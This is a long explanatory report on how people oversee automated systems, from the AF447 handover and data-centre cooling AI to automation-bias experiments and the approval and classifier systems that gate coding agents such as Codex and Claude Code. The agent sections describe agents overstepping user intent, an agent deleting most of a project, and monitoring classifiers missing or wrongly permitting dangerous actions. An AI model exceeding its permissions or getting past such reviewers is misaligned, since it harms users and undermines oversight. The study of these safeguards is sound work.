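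The airspeed readings were unreliable for only about a minute. Holding the existing nose angle and engine thrust would have kept the aircraft flying until the readings recovered. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but couldn't work out what was happening in time. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

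The BEA found several causes besides the pilot's inputs. The failure took the crew completely by surprise. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no clear message about it appeared in the cockpit. Neither co-pilot had practised flying manually or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. At one point, the second co-pilot took control and the first took it back almost at once without saying so.

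The stall warning added to the confusion. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the data used for the warning as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. The pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

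When the AI gives up control, the control room screen should state the reason ("two flow meters disagree on line 14"), not just that the AI is off. If a watchdog doesn't have enough data for an assessment, it should display "unknown", because an operator will assume a blank screen means nothing is wrong. One named person should have control, and anyone who takes over should say so aloud and hear a confirmation.

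Software that hands over at a loading ratio of 0.90 gives the operator time to understand the problem before the line reaches its limit. Process engineers use "bumpless transfer", in which manual control starts from the controller's last output so that a valve doesn't jump when the operator takes over. A grid tool can similarly leave basic voltage control running while it passes the larger decision to the operator.

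One accident can't show how often handovers fail, and pilots usually manage them. A grid operator may also have ten minutes to respond, while the crew had only seconds. But the crew had two trained people already watching the instruments, and many control rooms couldn't count on that.

### From recommendations to bounded control

From 2016, an AI recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres, and operators reviewed the recommendations and made the changes. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators learned useful things from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the AI control the cooling directly.

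Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the one that saves the most energy within the safety limits. It makes 288 decisions a day, so if each review took five minutes, one person would need 24 hours to review them all.

Operators instead set the limits in advance. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, so an error in the AI's copy of the limits would not be enough to cause harm. If the AI breaks a limit or loses its connection, the ordinary rule-based system takes over, and operators can also switch to it at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some energy savings for reliability. Savings still rose from 12%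 at launch to about 30% after some months.

This account comes from the company itself, and it gives the savings but not how often the fallback took over or an operator stepped in. Cooling is also unusually well suited to closed-loop control, because the system gets feedback on hundreds of actions a day and can correct a poor setting five minutes later. A utility, by contrast, may shed load once in several years, and it can't undo the hours customers spent without power.

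Process plants have started to do the same. In 2025, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and work through the plant's existing control system. The companies reported that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity, and that it needed less manual intervention.

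Less intervention is good if the agents are making fewer mistakes, but it also gives operators less practice. A plant that takes this approach should schedule regular periods of manual operation, on calm days and with the AI ready to resume. It should also time how long operators need to take over and use that figure to set the timer.

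## Do operators catch wrong AI recommendations?

People who review AI advice accept some of its wrong answers and reject some of its right ones. Researchers have shown this with pilots, doctors, teachers and military cadets, but have rarely tested grid or plant operators with deliberately wrong advice.

### Experiments in simulated control rooms

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that researchers in Turin and Dublin ran on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. One group had paper procedures and an unsorted alarm list, another had paper procedures and alarms sorted by priority, a third had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had on-screen procedures plus an AI that diagnosed the fault and recommended a response.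 After an hour of training, each participant dealt with three equipment failures, the last of which set off many alarms.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the group that had on-screen procedures with the group that had the AI, a total of 47 people. People with the AI acted sooner (after an average of 107 seconds in the first scenario, compared with 276 for the other group) and set the controls closer to the prescribed values. However, the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups.

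The AI seems to have reduced the workload. Its users reported less frustration. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) found that their pupils were also smaller, a sign of lower mental effort. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly in that analysis, which included 41 people.

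But the AI's users also understood less of the situation. Abbas and colleagues interrupted each scenario to ask participants what was happening and what they expected to happen next, and the AI group scored lower. The paper's abstract reports better awareness with the AI, but its detailed results show the opposite.

The experiment did not test whether people catch wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as the best possible and counted departures from them as errors. The software also withheld any exact setting that fell outside a range calculated by a separate model of the plant. The lower awareness is still a concern, because an operator who knows less about the plant is less likely to notice a bad recommendation.

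Amazu and colleagues found that many participants made little use of the AI and relied on the on-screen procedures instead. Some turned to the AI only when they were short of time, and so least able to check it. When the AI and the procedures seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI. Several did not immediately notice its recommendations.

The closest study to the grid example is *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), which tested an early AI tool at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The tool recommends how to keep a grid within its limits if a component fails. The only participant, an expert, worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid over three days, both with and without the tool.

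In five of the seven scenarios, the expert rated their trust in the tool at about 2 out of 5 and in the written procedures at about 3. The tool often recommended load shedding, which operators treat as a last resort, and it identified locations by number instead of by substation name. The expert never shed load, and said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

The researchers did not judge whether each recommendation was sound, so it is hard to tell how often the expert was right to reject the advice. In one scenario, the expert found a plan that removed every violation in a trial run, but left out a step when carrying it out, confident that it was unnecessary, and some violations remained. In another, the expert's solution with the tool disturbed the grid about half as much as the solution without it, but the expert had already seen the scenario by then.

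### The flight-simulator studies

Concern about automation bias grew out of flight-simulator studies in the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

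Users missed 41% of the events that the computer failed to announce, compared with 3% for people who had no computer. They followed the computer's recommendation about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted it.

Experienced pilots made the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with a false engine-fire message. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, even though the other engine readings were normal. About two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that had not been there. An operator's explanation in the log may therefore be sincere but wrong about what the instruments showed.

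### Cadets, teachers and doctors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

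The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. They estimated that when the AI was wrong, 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of the cadets switched to its answer. The study also reports lower figures of 9.0% and 3.9%, which include trials in which the AI was right. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that it was still being tested. This made little difference to the public.

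The cadets' training may have helped, but this comparison cannot show that it did. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice rounds and the public got 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and familiarity with AI grew a great deal in between.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. They varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the participants were more than 1,300 Greek teachers. The teachers corrected lenient scores at similar rates whatever the label, but were less likely to correct a harsh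 score if it was labelled as coming from an AI. The AI label widened the "grading fairness gap", which measures how far the revised marks were from fair ones, by 22%.

Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. An AI recommendation to shed load might seem prudent for the same reason, although the expert in the grid pilot rejected that kind of advice. The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI score were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. A utility that chooses the operators most comfortable with AI as reviewers may therefore get less scrutiny than it expects.

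Doctors also follow wrong AI recommendations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose recommendations were all sound. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

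DHInsights reports two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI misclassified patients' sensitivity to a treatment. Doctors overestimated how well the treatment worked, even though they could see which patients had recovered. In the second experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, and the doctors still did not notice this. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study. Operators may likewise fail to realize that an AI is wrong when they see the outcomes, especially if they see its interpretation first.

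In *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses and earned more for correct ones. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If 15% of flagged recommendations are bad, as in the earlier queue, explanations would prevent about five mistakes on sound recommendations for every extra mistake on a bad one. They would do more harm than good if approving a bad recommendation is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

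### When people reject sound advice

People also reject correct recommendations, a mistake researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, whose crew rejected the correct output of its combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient did. The radiologists often gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, which is a mistake when both come from the same image. A grid operator would make the same mistake by reading a faulty meter and taking the AI's matching recommendation as confirmation, when the AI had used the same meter.

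Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure seems much too high. It apparently counts everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, including those whose answer already matched the AI's. The AI was right in about half the trials, so 45% of all trials would be about 90% of those with correct advice. The cadets can hardly have disagreed with correct advice that often, since they were right in 77% of practice rounds.

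The same person can reject good advice and accept bad advice. People tend to reject advice when they already have a firm view, when it conflicts with normal practice, or when they have seen the adviser make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who introduced the term "algorithm aversion", found that people who had watched a forecasting model make errors were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People tend to accept bad advice when it is plausible, hard to check and from a source that is usually right, and when they are busy with something else.

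A utility's operators might therefore both reject an unfamiliar load-shedding plan that is sound and approve a familiar kind of switching action that is wrong. An override rate of 10% would not reveal either mistake, because it doesn't show which recommendations were wrong.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The table gives their results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

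| Images containing a target | Targets missed | Misses per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more convincing before they report one. The total number of misses still falls, but between the last two rows, targets become ten times rarer while misses fall only about fivefold. A utility that assumes reviewers stay equally accurate as its AI improves would overestimate the benefit of improving it.

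This could happen in the grid example, where cutting bad recommendations from ten in 1,000 to one in 1,000 would reduce their share of the operator's queue from 15% to about 2%. If operators behaved like the people searching images, they might miss more than one in four bad recommendations, up from about one in seven. Judging a recommendation takes more thought than finding a tool in a picture, so these figures are only a rough guide.

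People also seem to become less vigilant when an automated aid's reliability is constant. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulator and managed its fuel while watching an automated engine monitor. Those whose monitor had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose monitor alternated between high and low reliability. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

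A utility should not make its AI less reliable to keep operators alert, because the extra errors would probably do more harm than the added alertness would prevent. But a year without a bad recommendation is weak evidence that the operators would catch one.

### Why do people defer?

Researchers disagree about whether people defer to AI because they trust it too much, because they are saving effort, or because deferring is usually sensible. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

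Excess trust is the simplest explanation, and it fits the public in the West Point study, who barely distinguished between a well-tested adviser and one still being tested. It fits the teachers less well. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) indicates that what people say about AI can differ from what they do with its output. Telling operators that the AI makes mistakes may therefore change their opinion of it without changing their decisions.

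Mosier and Skitka favoured the second explanation, that automation bias is a mental shortcut in which people rely on the computer's advice instead of searching carefully for information. The 1993 simulator study supports this, since people caught nearly all the failures when watching the engine monitor was their only task. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, even though they generally gave its predictions too little weight.

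The third explanation is that it is reasonable to defer to a source that is usually right. Suppose 990 of the grid tool's 1,000 recommendations are right, and the operator's own check is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the operator will wrongly object to 99 sound recommendations and rightly object to nine bad ones. When the two disagree, the AI is right 92% of the time. An operator who always deferred would let the nine bad recommendations through but avoid blocking the 99 sound ones.

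On this view, following a wrong recommendation does not by itself show bias. Researchers would have to show that the person should have known better, given the source's record and the other evidence. Skitka and colleagues' experiment meets this test because participants knew the gauges were always right. So do cases where an operator could have checked a meter in seconds and did not. The doctors in Pakistan are harder to judge, because a doctor unsure of a diagnosis may have good reason to follow a model that is usually right.

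Deferring to the AI can be a bad policy for operator review even when each decision to defer is reasonable. In the example, if following a bad recommendation does more than 11 times as much harm as blocking a sound one, the operator should act on every objection, even though most of them will be wrong. The utility also employs the operator to add information that the AI lacks, and an operator who approves everything because the AI has a good record adds none.

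All three causes probably contribute, and how much each matters depends on the task. In a busy control room, effort seems most likely to be the main cause, because checking takes time and the operator has other work. Operators are more likely to look closely at rare and consequential decisions, such as shedding load, and whether they defer may then depend more on how much information they have that the AI lacks.

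### What applies to trained operators and flagged cases?

Professional experience does not seem to prevent automation bias. Airline pilots shut down a healthy engine, and doctors and teachers missed errors within their own fields. Operators probably also search less when they are busy or when errors are rare, since researchers have found this tendency in many kinds of task.

The exact error rates are much less likely to carry over. A cadet in a survey had seconds to classify an aircraft, whereas a grid operator may have ten minutes, written procedures, independent meters and a colleague to call. The operator also knows that a mistake could cut power to a city. But the experiments contained far more errors than a control room would. The advice was wrong about half the time in the West Point study, and every score that the teachers reviewed was wrong. Operators who see a bad recommendation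 once a month may do worse than people who see one every few minutes.

When an operator disagrees with the AI, deferring to it is sensible in general but a mistake if the recommendation has been flagged. In the earlier queue of about 50 sound recommendations and nine bad ones, an operator who is right 90% of the time would wrongly object to about five of the sound ones and rightly object to about eight of the bad ones. The operator is therefore right in 62% of disagreements over flagged recommendations, compared with 8% of disagreements across all recommendations.

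This depends on the operator judging unusual cases well. If the operator's accuracy on flagged recommendations falls to 80%, they wrongly object to about ten sound ones and rightly object to about seven bad ones, so the AI is again right in most disagreements. Bainbridge argues that operators lose skills they seldom use, which makes such a fall plausible. Acting on the objections would still be worthwhile if bad recommendations do much more harm than blocking sound ones does.

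A flag may also raise vigilance directly, because it shows the operator that something is unusual and, if the software gives the reason, where to look. None of these experiments tested that. The effect could wear off, since most flags in the example are false and operators may learn to expect flagged cases to be fine.

Flags can make people less careful with whatever isn't flagged. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied specialists who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers using it detected the cancer 21% of the time, while readers without it detected the same cancers 46% of the time. Operators of the grid tool may similarly take a missing flag as a sign that a recommendation is safe. Even if they review flagged recommendations more carefully, they could be less careful with the bad ones that the detector misses.

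When AI advice was wrong, most of these experiments found failure rates above HSE's planning figure of one in ten. A utility should therefore treat that figure as optimistic until it has measured its own operators on realistic flagged cases.

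## How do AI agents ask for approval, and how do people respond?

Far more people approve the actions of AI agents than work in control rooms, and the companies that make the agents can count what those people click. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on the user's computer. One task may take a coding agent hundreds of steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. A wrong step can delete a year's work or send a password to a stranger, so the agent stops before some steps and shows the user an approval prompt.

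### Permissions as an operating envelope

An agent's permissions are its operating limits. It can take some actions without approval, needs approval for others and is barred from the rest. These limits mostly concern where the agent acts and whether anyone can undo the result, whereas a grid limit is usually a number, such as 100 megawatts.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, describes two layers of control for the company's coding agent, Codex. The operating system enforces a sandbox, which by default lets Codex change files only in the project folder and blocks its internet access. An approval policy determines when Codex must ask to go beyond these limits. Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project without asking, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or go online. A destructive action in a connected app always needs approval if the app labels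 it as destructive.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before most edits and commands. It now normally starts in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called the classifier, checks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, most edits inside the project skip the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as changing a live production system, deleting cloud storage in bulk, or a "force push", which can overwrite a project's shared history. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific action. Typing "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user hasn't named the branch of the project that the agent may overwrite.

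The French developer Mistral has a simpler rule. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its Work agent stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system such as Gmail. A one-line reply to a colleague therefore needs approval, as does deleting an important message. The rule is easy to remember, but it probably produces many prompts for trivial actions.

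Claude Code's classifier applies limits that the user types in conversation, such as "don't push", but these can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which works in every mode.

### How software replaced most of the prompts

OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode is Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent decides whether Codex may leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted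 someone. OpenAI says Auto-review reduces interruptions by a factor of roughly 200 overall.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions in two stages. A fast, strict check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A slower check then re-examined only the flagged actions and cut the false flags to 0.4%. But it also released some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught, so the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. A utility faces the same trade-off between false flags and missed dangers when it sets a review threshold.

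The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve something. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force push.

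The table sets the two systems beside a possible arrangement for the grid tool.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review | Grid tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Most edits in the project folder | Edits and offline commands in the project folder | Small voltage adjustments |
| Runs if an automatic check passes | Most other commands | Going online, edits elsewhere | Switching within all limits |
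| Needs clear authorisation from a person | Force push, production changes | High-risk actions | Load shedding |
| Barred | Sending secrets to outsiders | Critical-risk actions | Opening a line already out of service |

In both systems, an action does not run if the automatic reviewer does not return a decision. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user is now the fallback for the software that replaced them as reviewer, and will see few prompts until something has gone wrong. Bainbridge described the same arrangement in process plants.

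OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that their unprompted background research is read-only. An OpenAI manager later said that people had criticised the cautious initial settings because the agent constantly asked permission, and that the company would adjust them, according to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026). A person must still approve every purchase made through the agents' payment feature with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

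### What users do with the prompts

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering account, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). About half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

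For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that mishandled files or had a flaw that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. A few involved both.

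An uninformative prompt typically shows a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The user could read the file first, but doing that for every prompt would remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

In the 80 reports of automatic approval, nobody was reading the prompts, so these are not examples of careless reading. They show that too many prompts can lead people to remove the safeguard. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A control room can prevent this by not letting the operator on duty disable the hold.

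Faults in the surrounding software contributed to 218 of the reports, and faults in the AI model to 168, so review was often one cause among several. The collection also cannot be used to estimate how often review fails, because people post about an agent that wiped a drive, but hardly anyone posts about a prompt they read and correctly refused.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

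About 77% of the same people said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when the request is unexpected. Some 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. If they behave as they say, they are using a rough version of the cost rule. But these are volunteers describing themselves, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

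### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of requests if 95% were sound.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are bad. A careful reviewer rejects exactly those 50, while a careless reviewer rejects 50 at random and catches two or three of the bad ones. Both have an approval rate of 95% and an override rate of 5%, so they differ only in their catch rate, the share of bad requests that a reviewer rejects.

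The approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, because a reviewer cannot catch more bad requests than they reject:

catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / (share of requests that are bad)

Whether a high approval rate is worrying depends on how many of the recommendations in the queue are bad. In the earlier queue, about nine of the 59 recommendations escalated each day were bad. An operator who approved 95% of the 59 would reject about three, and so catch at most a third of the bad ones.

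The ceiling is uninformative when bad requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who rejects 3% could be catching all the bad ones or none of them. The approval rate would not reveal a decline either, because it would rise by only 0.1 percentage points if that reviewer went from catching every bad request to catching none and treated sound ones as before.

Anthropic also points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. This could mean people read plans more closely than commands, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, so many of those plans may have been unfinished.

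An automatic reviewer can approve nearly all real requests and still catch most violations. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues measured the approval rate on requests that users had approved, and some of the users' approvals may have been mistakes.

Anthropic measured how often people catch a bad request by using a seeded error, which is a known-bad request placed in the reviewer's queue. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

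Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Both rates are below the 20% minimum that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer when modeling fatigue. Repetition may not explain the whole decline, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers would also have added little as a second check on the classifier. It let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

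Anthropic was deciding whether to make auto mode the default and had a commercial interest in the test's result. The testers were not working on their own code, knew they were in a study and had nothing at stake, so real users would probably refuse more often. Still, users would have to do several times better than the testers to close the gap between 14% and 89%.

The company's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

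### When people write their own rules

If people approve too much when a prompt interrupts them, deciding in advance might help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed before the data came in. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

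One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI reviewer approved eight necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote a policy by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

The people with policies blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for step-by-step approval and 54% with the AI reviewer. The difference from step-by-step approval was statistically significant, but the difference from the AI reviewer was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

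Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the day began that the assistant should never take a particular action, but had written a rule that led to a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases.

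In the full sample, people shown an overreaching action approved it 40% of the time under step-by-step approval and 67% of the time under their own policies. Yan does not conclude that writing a policy made people more willing to approve, because the two groups saw different prompts. Everyone in the step-by-step group saw all seven overreaching actions, while people with policies saw only those covered by their own "ask" rules. A participant who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt about the bank transactions, so the people who did get one were probably more inclined to approve. The comparison was also exploratory, and Yan recruited some of the policy group later, without random assignment.

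This selection doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If we count actions blocked by a rule as refusals and actions allowed by a rule as approvals, the policy group let through 148 of 245, or 60%. Among the first 94 participants, whom Yan assigned at random, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the step-by-step group, but the policy group had only 16 members. The evidence that this kind of policy protected people less is fairly good, but there is little evidence about why. Perhaps participants felt their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

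Not all the overreach was harmful. Many people would be glad if an agent called the airport to confirm their flight, and everyone in the policy group who saw a request to do this approved it, as did 88% of the step-by-step group. Excluding that request, the approval rates are 61% for the policy group and 32% for the step-by-step group, so the gap remains.

### How a consumer differs from an operator

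Participants in the step-by-step group spent about eight seconds on each decision, while the operator in the load-shedding example has ten minutes and other evidence to check. Operators are also trained for the job, and their mistakes affect thousands of other people. A consumer reviewing an agent mostly risks their own files or money, and an approval prompt often interrupts something else they are doing.

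The operator judges whether an action is safe for the grid, and measurements and calculations can help to answer that. The consumer must also judge whether the agent is doing what they meant. The consumer has more information about this than any classifier, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes on this question. The paid testers had less of this advantage because the projects were not their own, but they hardly needed it to recognise a clearly dangerous command.

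A consumer can often approve an AI agent's future actions along with the current one. According to OpenAI's help pages, the approval card in ChatGPT may offer "Always allow" as well as "Allow once". An operator's approval of a load shed, by contrast, covers only that load shed, and the next one should get a new review.

The 13.6% catch rate is therefore a poor estimate of how a trained operator would handle a rare, serious case. It is more relevant to routine approvals. Operators' work will resemble that of Anthropic's testers if a utility asks them to approve dozens of small switching actions every shift, when nearly all the actions are sound and each is described by little more than a device number. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its classifier did much better than the testers.

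## What makes operator review more reliable?

A utility can change what its operators see, when they see the AI's recommendation, how they practise and how it tests them. Researchers have tried most of these changes, but rarely with grid operators. In one small study, approval screens that showed more evidence prevented many wrong approvals. General warnings have had mixed results.

### Warning people about AI errors

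Warnings take almost no effort to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples were diseased by judging whether each had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, which all had the same mix of cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

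| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | No accuracy figure | 29% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 adults) | No warning | about 30% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% |
| 3 (243 adults) | No warning | 35% |
| | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |
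| | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message worked clearly better than no message, but only in the second half of the samples. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" messages could be due to chance. Neither message made people reject more good advice.

The third experiment repeated the second, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People without the AI rarely misclassified these samples, so its advice caused most of the errors, and the warning prevented few of them. When everyone then worked without the AI, the error rates were 15% for people who had seen the warning, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for those who had never had AI advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group's error rate differed significantly from that of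 the group that never had AI advice. But the 15% and 24% rates did not differ significantly, so this evidence is weak.

Knowing the AI's approximate error rate did not keep people from making errors either. In the first experiment, people who received no accuracy figure estimated the rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still made the most errors.

An operator who sees the same warning every shift will probably stop noticing it. NERC's November 2024 white paper warns that demanding constant, extreme attention backfires, so telling operators to concentrate harder is no solution. A more specific message, such as "three of the tool's last ten recommendations for this substation were wrong", might help by showing the operator which recommendations to check.

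### Asking for the operator's judgement first

People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it. Software can ask the operator for a judgement before showing the AI's recommendation, a form of what *Show me the evidence* (2026) calls cognitive forcing. In simulated court cases, Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that wrong AI advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards.

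In the best-known test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary recommendations and explanations with designs that made people ask for the AI's answer, commit to their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that this kind of design reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall performance. Participants in the 2021 test gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

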